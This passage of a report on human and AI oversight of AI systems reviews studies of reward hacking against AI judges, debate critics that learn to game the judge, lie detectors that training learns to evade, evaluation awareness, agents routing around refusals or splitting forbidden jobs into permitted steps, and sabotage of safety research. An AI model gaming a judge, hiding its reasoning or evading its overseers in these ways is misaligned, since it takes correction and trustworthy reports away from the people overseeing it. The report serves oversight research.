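Researchers disagree about what determines how fast this happens. A judge may fail once the model catches up with it, in which case every judge goes out of date as models improve. Or the judge's own quality may matter most. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end, and that a judge with a large lead over its model failed about three times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. This favours the second explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the matter. Nearly all the judges were also larger than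 the models they judged, while safety researchers worry most about weaker judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker AI judge with help from a critic. One model plays two roles. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it attacks Alice's solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. After training, the developer discards Bob and keeps the model to solve problems as Alice.

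| What the model was trained on | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| The weak judge's verdicts after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain in accuracy is small, and the researchers care more that accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob's help as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when the peak has passed, so a method that doesn't get worse with further training is valuable.

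Bob also learned to hack the judge. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but may also have stopped Bob from explaining subtle faults. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even in the shorter critiques Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained an "irrefutable flaw".

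Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design and improve the rules of the debate and audit the results, but not to judge each answer. People did that work here when they noticed that Bob was winning too often and changed the rules. They needed an answer key to know that accuracy had collapsed, but they didn't need to resist Bob's arguments. The method also depends on Alice and Bob both trying to win, because two copies of a misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge.

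Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong enough training against any unchanging judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws. That would apply to both trained human graders and AI judges.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic can help a judge without further training of either, but it doesn't always. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

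The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where the critic failed, it was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique to read. Online workers who saw Sonnet's suggestions seem to have deferred in much the same way. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that giving a judge a second opinion can make it less careful in forming its own.

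Where the critic helped, it mostly did so by reducing the judge's approvals of wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so an organisation could skip the later rounds of debate.

### Checkers that fall further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as the gap between the checker and the checked system grows. AI models played four games in which one side tried to get past the other's oversight. The researchers rated each side with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the other side's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

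$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins about one game in eleven. But a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't always mean a 400-point gap in a particular game, since some games favour the overseer.

The researchers then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which checked a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For each game, they chose the best number of steps and estimated the chance of success across a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

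| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other players in finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the systems under oversight are stronger. Debate did best because the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success at misleading them barely changed. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

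The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the estimates depend on the trends continuing. The results are also for AI overseers, not people, so they don't show that a trained person would do better than a weaker AI. But they are evidence against the idea that an organisation can always replace human judgment with a chain of AI checkers. Such a chain also has to start with a model that somebody already trusts.

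### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could avoid the problem of persuasive text by looking at what happens inside the model that wrote it. One method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), uses this information to decide which answers need an expert's attention. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama and Qwen models.

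The developer collects answers labelled truthful or deceptive and trains a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell them apart. This classifier then scores each answer that graders compare for training. Suspicious answers go to a trusted expert, and the rest go to a cheaper grader who is easier to fool. The developer then trains a reward model on all the verdicts, as in ordinary RLHF.

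SOLiD worked better in larger models. With the detector set to flag 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in the smallest Llama model and 14% in the largest. Even 14% is far more than the 1% of lies the detector missed in the training data, so training seems to have favoured lies the detector couldn't detect.

The expert's workload depends on how closely the detector's training examples match the answers it screens. Suppose a Qwen model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them deceptive, and the detector catches 90% of the lies. A detector trained on matching examples wrongly flags 1.9% of the honest answers, so the expert reads about 630 answers. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 43% to 67%, so the expert would have to read between 4,500 and 6,800 answers.

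Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version with no expert, which rejected every flagged answer. It did almost as well when false alarms were rare. In good conditions, a detector can therefore replace people in this part of the work, though somebody still has to label its training examples. The experiment's conditions were unusually good because a careful reader could always identify the lie from the text of the conversation.

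Another kind of tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic trains such a tool. One part writes a description of the activity, and a second part tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training gives a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, it found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning.

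Like pull request descriptions, these translations are fluent and plausible, but the training rewards a close reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. An investigator who relies on them has to check them against other evidence.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but translating models' internal activity into text has gone better and now supports monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for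 Interpretability* (2025).

These statements weaken the argument for moving money from human judgment to interpretability now, but they leave the longer-term question open. Hubinger hoped that interpretability would keep working as models improve, and the SOLiD results are consistent with that. Nobody has yet shown that interpretability can replace the people who decide what to do about a warning.

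### Control and the loss of visibility

AI control tries to limit harm by restricting what an AI system can access, watching what it does and stopping actions that look unsafe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor's alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. If people have to confirm the most disruptive responses, such as halting a hospital's scheduling system, their judgment could become a bottleneck. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points to security analysts, who receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of whom report burnout. Control reduces the number of decisions people have to make, but those that remain can be urgent, and mistakes can be harmful.

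Monitoring also depends on being able to see what a model is doing, and that is getting harder. A monitor is usually an advanced AI model that reads another model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), which covers tests of leading models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

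One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When models write down less of their reasoning, human auditors, however well trained, have less to check, and so do the AI checkers that might replace them. The trend mainly strengthens the case for tools that look inside the model.

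Models also suspect more often that they are being tested. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic looked inside the finished model for signs that such a suspicion had affected a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5, according to figures that cheema (2026) took from the company's report in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

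Tests may make models look better or worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so tests may still rank models correctly even when the scores are inaccurate.

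### Who decides that the checker works

Someone has to establish that an AI checker works before an organisation relies on it. A second AI can check the first, but then the organisation needs a reason to trust the second, so eventually a person has to decide. If an AI system can persuade that person to approve a bad pull request, perhaps it can also persuade them to trust a bad checker. On this view, AI checkers can't replace trained human judgment, because people need that judgment to choose the checkers.

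Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes how the problem could grow when AI systems help to build their successors. Each generation may pass on its blind spots, so that a model asked to check its work carefully teaches the next one only to appear careful. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He wants to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well, though they would still need grounds for that trust.

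Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed version of this argument. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Reviewers might miss a mistake in an individual result. Even if every result is sound, the overall conclusion could be wrong because people counted related evidence as independent. For example, ten papers might each suggest that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

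Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a scheming model has a probability p of passing each of n tests, and there is a probability c that the tests share a false assumption that would let it pass them all. Its chance of passing every test is

$$c + (1-c)\,p^{n}$$

If ten independent tests each have a 50% chance of catching a scheming model, the model will get past all of them only about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that lets the model through, it will get through about 10% of the time. Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly lower this figure, because they would rely on the same assumption.

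Bowkis and colleagues describe several sources of shared error. AI agents may be trained on the same data or even be copies of one model, human reviewers share biases, and researchers use the same methods. More AI checkers from the same developer might therefore add little. Adding people helps only if they don't share the assumption behind the error, so an expert who works from a different theory could be worth more than a large panel of people who were all trained the same way.

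In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistaken assessment. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can depend on this, because researchers might discover the mistake through a dangerous model that is already in use.

### Testing the checker on known answers

The regress argument is weaker when people can test a checker on cases with known answers. Suppose an organisation gives a checker 500 pull requests, each with one planted fault, and it finds 475 of the faults. Because the organisation already knows the right answers, the validator only has to count the faults found, and neither the checker's arguments nor a well-written pull request description can sway that count. A similar test on sound requests would measure false alarms.

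This kind of validation takes far less resistance to persuasion than judging every output. A reviewer who approves 10,000 pull requests reads 10,000 descriptions, any of which might be misleading, while a person who validates a checker might study only one report about the test. The audit that Elasky and colleagues propose would be just as simple. It would measure, before anyone uses a critic, whether the critic beats the judge on known cases and whether the judge checks what the critic writes.

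The number of known faults needed to test a checker depends on how rare its misses have to be. If the checker finds every fault in a random sample of n, the organisation can be about 95% confident that it misses at most 3/n of such faults. The organisation therefore needs about 300 known faults to show a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. People can plant that many coding mistakes, but that many examples of rare kinds of deception would be hard to obtain.

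Validating a checker once won't be enough if a developer then trains a model against it. In Wang's experiments, the strongest judge initially accepted 16% of one model's wrong answers and 22% of another's. After 100 to 150 training steps, it accepted 47% and 54%. The judge hadn't changed, but the models had learned to write wrong answers it would accept, so a test before training would have badly underestimated its errors.

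Wang also tried to use measurements made before training to predict how far each judge would be fooled, but a test on new judges was inconclusive. A judge's size is a poor guide too, since three judges of roughly equal size from different model families differed greatly in how deeply the models fooled them. An organisation therefore has to test the checker again on fresh answers from the trained model. This is still mostly counting, but somebody has to produce a new answer key. The developer could also avoid training the model directly on the checker's scores, as SOLiD does by using its detector only to choose who grades an answer.

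Test awareness complicates validation less if people plant the faults themselves, because a planted fault is there whether or not any model detects the test. But the checker is usually an AI model too, and it might work more carefully when it detects a test. Mixing planted faults into its ordinary work would make tests harder to detect.

The reply is weakest for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a model's performance on a set of honesty tests is any evidence of how a much more capable model will behave. As substitutes, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can settle but other people can't, or finished research projects whose results came out too late for the model to have learned them. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

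Someone must then judge whether performance on these substitutes carries over to the real question. They can't settle this by counting, and an AI system could argue persuasively for the wrong conclusion. The risk grows if AI agents eventually write the safety assessments themselves, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. People would face far fewer such arguments than if they judged every output, but each mistake would do more harm. Suppose a checker reads 100,000 pull requests, of which 1,000 are bad. If it misses 5% of the bad ones, 50 get through. If the person validating the checker wrongly accepts that the test cases were representative, and the true miss rate is 40%, 400 get through.

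Validators therefore need to know the subject well enough to notice which kinds of fault the test cases leave out, and enough statistics to recognise evidence that isn't independent. Lessons in spotting flattery or padded descriptions would help them much less. An organisation may need only a handful of validators, so it could afford months of training for each, as with Bowman's panel.

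## Where unaided human judgment remains a meaningful safeguard

Someone who counts how many planted faults a checker has found doesn't need to be hard to persuade. Organisations can design some other oversight jobs similarly, so that a deceptive system gains little by arguing well.

Suppose such a system sends one harmful proposal to one reviewer. Let e be the chance that the checks open to the reviewer would reveal the harm. Let s be the chance that the reviewer makes those checks and acts on the result, whatever the system has written. The reviewer then stops the proposal with probability

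$$e \times s$$

A persuader works mainly by talking the reviewer out of a check or explaining away its result. Training people to resist persuasion makes them more likely to run the checks and act on the results, which helps much more when the checks would reveal most harmful proposals. Raising that likelihood from 60% to 80% stops another 18 in every hundred harmful proposals if the checks would reveal 90% of them, but only another two if the checks would reveal 10%.

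### What lets a person stop a deceptive system

A high e requires a check whose result doesn't depend on what the persuader says. The evidence for this condition is indirect. None of the quiz takers whom Claude misled could look anything up, so we can't tell from that experiment how much a check would have helped. An open-ended search isn't enough, because people who researched answers online in Recchia and colleagues' study still grew more confident in wrong ones. The check should have a definite result, as when a reviewer opens a folder to see whether the test file is there.

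Approval prompts often don't provide a meaningful safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Confidentiality can also limit human review. AISI points out that an action may involve sensitive information that a human auditor isn't allowed to see, and wants tools that can redact or paraphrase it.

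The reviewer is also safer if the persuader has few tries and little or no conversation with them. The evidence about conversation is good, at least for political opinions. AI models persuaded people more in a chat than with a single message, and their lead over coached debaters depended on the length and speed of their replies. The case for limiting tries is arithmetic, since even a small chance of fooling someone adds up over many attempts.

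A refusal doesn't always reduce the number of attempts an agent has left. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the agent can finish the job without opening a sensitive file, but if the reviewer objected to the job itself, the agent may reach the same result through a step that nobody thought to forbid.

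Overseers who decide in advance when to refuse give a persuasive agent less to argue about. If their rule requires a signed request, the agent has to produce one, whereas without the rule it could argue that a signature isn't needed this time. A plea for an exception also becomes a reason for suspicion. The case for this rests on reasoning, since the closest experiments show only that people are willing to set rules. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people tried ConLeash, a permission tool that lets users set limits, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one company. They granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. The study did not test whether such limits stop an agent that is trying to deceive its user.

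A rule can also fail when an agent divides a forbidden job into permitted steps. An agent might be allowed to read customer files, write summaries and email a partner company, but not to send customer data outside the company. A reviewer who sees only the email may have no reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions in such cases, using one of four screens. The conventional screen showed neither the written policy nor the agent's earlier actions, so a reviewer who relied on it couldn't have applied a rule about the whole sequence.

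Cheap refusal helps because the reviewer can then act on slight doubts. Let C be the cost of refusing a good proposal, and H the harm from approving a bad one. Refusal is the better choice when the chance that the proposal is bad exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a delay costs £200 and a wrong approval costs £2 million, the reviewer should refuse unless the chance of harm is below about one in 10,000. The persuader then has to remove almost all doubt, whereas if the two errors cost the same, it only has to make approval seem more likely right than wrong. This is also a theoretical argument, and it assumes that the reviewer weighs the organisation's costs. A reviewer who gets blamed for every delay, but seldom for a bad approval, will need much stronger doubts before refusing.

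The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that stepping in requires both the understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Giving people responsibility for oversight without that control creates an illusion of safety.

Several people who judge independently can do better than one. If two reviewers each have a 72% chance of stopping a proposal, their misses are unrelated, and either can block it, they have a 92% chance of stopping it together. The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that reviewers' misses are unrelated is weaker. Voting added little to people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates. If both reviewers rely on the same check, they will both miss any problem that check doesn't catch.

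If the question is what people want, their own view is the standard by definition. A persuader could still change what someone says they want. The effect of AI persuasion on political opinions had mostly worn off months later, so an answer given right after a conversation may not last. It is safer to ask before the AI system has argued its case, and to ask again later if the decision can wait. People have no special authority over the facts behind their wishes. A patient can decide that avoiding pain matters more to her than living longer, but an AI system could still mislead her about which treatment is less painful.

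An oversight job doesn't need to meet all of these conditions. When refusing has few downsides, reviewers can make up for a missing check by turning down anything they can't verify. Adding reviewers helps less if they all have to rely on the same persuasive text.

### One deletion and thousands of reports

Suppose a hospital's AI agent asks to delete an archive of old patient records and all its backups. The hospital's written rule allows this only if the retention date in the records office's register has passed and no patient in the archive has an open legal claim. The agent can't edit the register or the list of claims. Now suppose graders at an AI company score thousands of long research reports written by a model, and the company trains the model on their scores.

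| Condition | Deleting the archive | Grading the reports |
|---|---|---|
| A check that doesn't rely on the AI system | Two lookups, which take minutes | Rerunning the experiments, which could take days for each report |
| Few tries and little conversation | One written request, and a refusal closes the matter | Thousands of tries, with a reward for whatever convinces graders |
| A rule fixed beforehand | Two tests with yes-or-no answers | A scoring guide that still leaves graders to decide whether the research is sound |
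| Cheap refusal, with authority | Another week of storage | A wrong rejection teaches the model to avoid good work |
| Several independent judges | A second person can repeat the lookups | A second grader doubles a large workload and may share the same blind spots |
| A question about what people want | Mostly settled when the hospital wrote the rule | Only in deciding which research is worth doing |

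The person who approves the deletion can be a strong safeguard without knowing more than the agent. The main danger is that the command deletes something other than what the request describes. A half-hour lesson could cover this, with practice on commands that name the wrong archive and on urgent requests that fail one of the checks. To use invented figures, if the checks would reveal 95% of harmful requests and the lesson raises the chance that the reviewer follows them from 90% to 98%, the share of harmful requests that get through falls from 14.5% to 6.9%. Adding a second untrained reviewer instead of the lesson would cut it to about 2% if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, so the hospital might add a second reviewer before it designs a longer course. The support for this case is still mostly argument, because the experiments on AI persuasion didn't give people a written rule to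 apply.

More direct evidence about long research reports is discouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors estimated the chance that a piece of AI research contained sabotage. Sabotage was present in 55 of their 104 assignments.

| Estimated chance needed to raise an alarm | Alarms on sabotaged research | Alarms on sound research |
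|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |

No threshold caught most of the sabotage without many false alarms. At the 70% threshold, auditors were almost as likely to raise an alarm about sound research as about sabotage, so even fairly confident suspicions meant little. Sabotage would also be much rarer in ordinary work. If a share p of the research is sabotaged, and auditors raise alarms on a share t of the sabotaged work and a share f of the sound work, the share of alarms that are real is

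$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

At the 50% threshold, if one project in a hundred were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the projects auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged. Among 10,000 projects, they would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 3,435 of the 9,900 sound ones. The study presents this as an illustration, because auditors might behave differently if they knew that sabotage was rare.

Even after very successful training, most of the auditors' alarms would be false if sabotage is rare. Suppose about 1% of the work is sabotaged, and trained auditors catch 80% of the sabotage but also flag 20% of the sound work. Only about 4% of their alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, auditors could flag only about 0.8% of the sound work. Grading differs from the task in the study because a grader also has to compare honest reports of different quality, but a grader who can't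 spot sabotage may well reward it.

Training would do more good if the company also changed the graders' job. It could pick a small random sample of reports after the model had submitted them, and have a few specialists rerun the key experiments. The specialists would need enough subject knowledge to choose which experiments to repeat, but they could then check the results without relying on the report. Teaching every grader to notice flattery or padding wouldn't give them that independent check.

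### What weakens human review in practice

Reviewers can lose much of this protection through ordinary work. One cause is the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that combining several people's verdicts may not correct this, because people who see the same stream of mostly good items tend to make the same mistakes. So even if two reviewers work separately, the hospital may not get two independent chances to catch a bad request.

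The study's field experiment explores a possible remedy by varying how often rare cases appear among the items on which reviewers get feedback, while leaving the real stream unchanged. An organisation could do something similar by planting errors. If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, adding 50 planted ones raises the proportion of bad requests in what reviewers see from 1% to almost 6%, with only 5% more reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But planted errors could also make reviewers too suspicious, so the organisation would need to count false alarms as well.

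Pressure to approve can lead users to stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some did so knowing the risk, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Before the ConLeash test, 3 of the 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

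Reviewers may not notice when they stop checking. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes seemed low or when they trusted the AI. One participant said they were "more mindless" when rushing. Some had decided not to check unimportant work, but others noticed the lapse only afterwards. A deceptive agent could exploit this by making a consequential action look routine.

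A high approval rate doesn't prove that the agent is reliable, since people also approve requests out of habit or fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring whether reviewers still spend longer on complicated requests and ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. They also advise against rewarding reviewers for speed or letting people oversee work they stand to gain from. They acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

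A clearer interface doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Unwarranted confidence could make a reviewer less likely to refuse approval.

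Agent products increasingly deal with approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain any damage. Anthropic reports that this reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%, so a reviewer could give each remaining prompt more than six times as much attention. This could strengthen human judgment if the sandbox's limits are set correctly, so that the remaining prompts include the dangerous actions. Even then, an agent can do more than the user wanted without crossing a limit, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* experienced.

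Other products ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. A plan is easier to understand than a list of commands, but the agent writes it, so the reviewer is again judging the agent's description of its work. A deceptive agent could write a harmless plan and then depart from it. Approving a plan is a reasonable way to decide what the agent should do, but irreversible steps still need their own check.

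### The dispute over DeepMind's safety case

AI companies also rely on human oversight in safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe to use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, even if it were misaligned. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. To cause severe harm, an AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people and understand its own situation well enough. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

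*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found too little evidence for the safety case's claim about oversight and pointed to disasters that needed no stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, one bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases show that a single accepted change can cause enormous harm under ordinary oversight, but because they were accidents, they don't show how well reviewers resist deception.

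The reviewers also doubt that AI systems would receive the same oversight as employees. An AI system can produce more than people can review, many copies of it may fail in the same way, and companies gain by relaxing approvals. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI systems also help write the monitoring software, a misaligned system could weaken the oversight of its successors.

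DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Their criticism mainly shows that "default oversight" is too vague to evaluate, not that Gemini was dangerous. DeepMind didn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can refuse it, how quickly they can step in or how they can shut the system down. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a reviewer would have a reliable check and the authority to act on it. Barrett and colleagues want evidence of how reviewers perform in realistic tests against a system that tries to get past them, and evidence that the layers of oversight don't all fail together.

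### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make training a legal requirement for people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that sift job applications. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The article doesn't specify a number of training hours or a test that overseers have to pass.

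The European Commission's *Article 14* text places related duties on the company that supplies the system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since knowing about a rhetorical trick didn't seem to protect judges in the detective-story debates.

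At least two trained people must separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits before an organisation acts on it. This is close to the condition that several people judge independently. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some regulated products, the European Commission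 can limit the Article 14 requirements if product law already gives equal protection.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so an organisation can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system?*, 2026). Even a qualified reviewer may not make oversight effective. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines courts where judges review every output of a decision-support system. Although judges have legal expertise and the authority to overrule the system, Banks concludes that overseeing it is too big a task for them alone.

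A weaker duty already covers AI systems in general. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since July's amendment, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The programmer reviewing pull requests will usually fall under this duty alone, because writing software doesn't in itself make a coding agent high-risk. The employer could probably comply by offering a suitable course, without measuring whether the programmer then catches more false descriptions.
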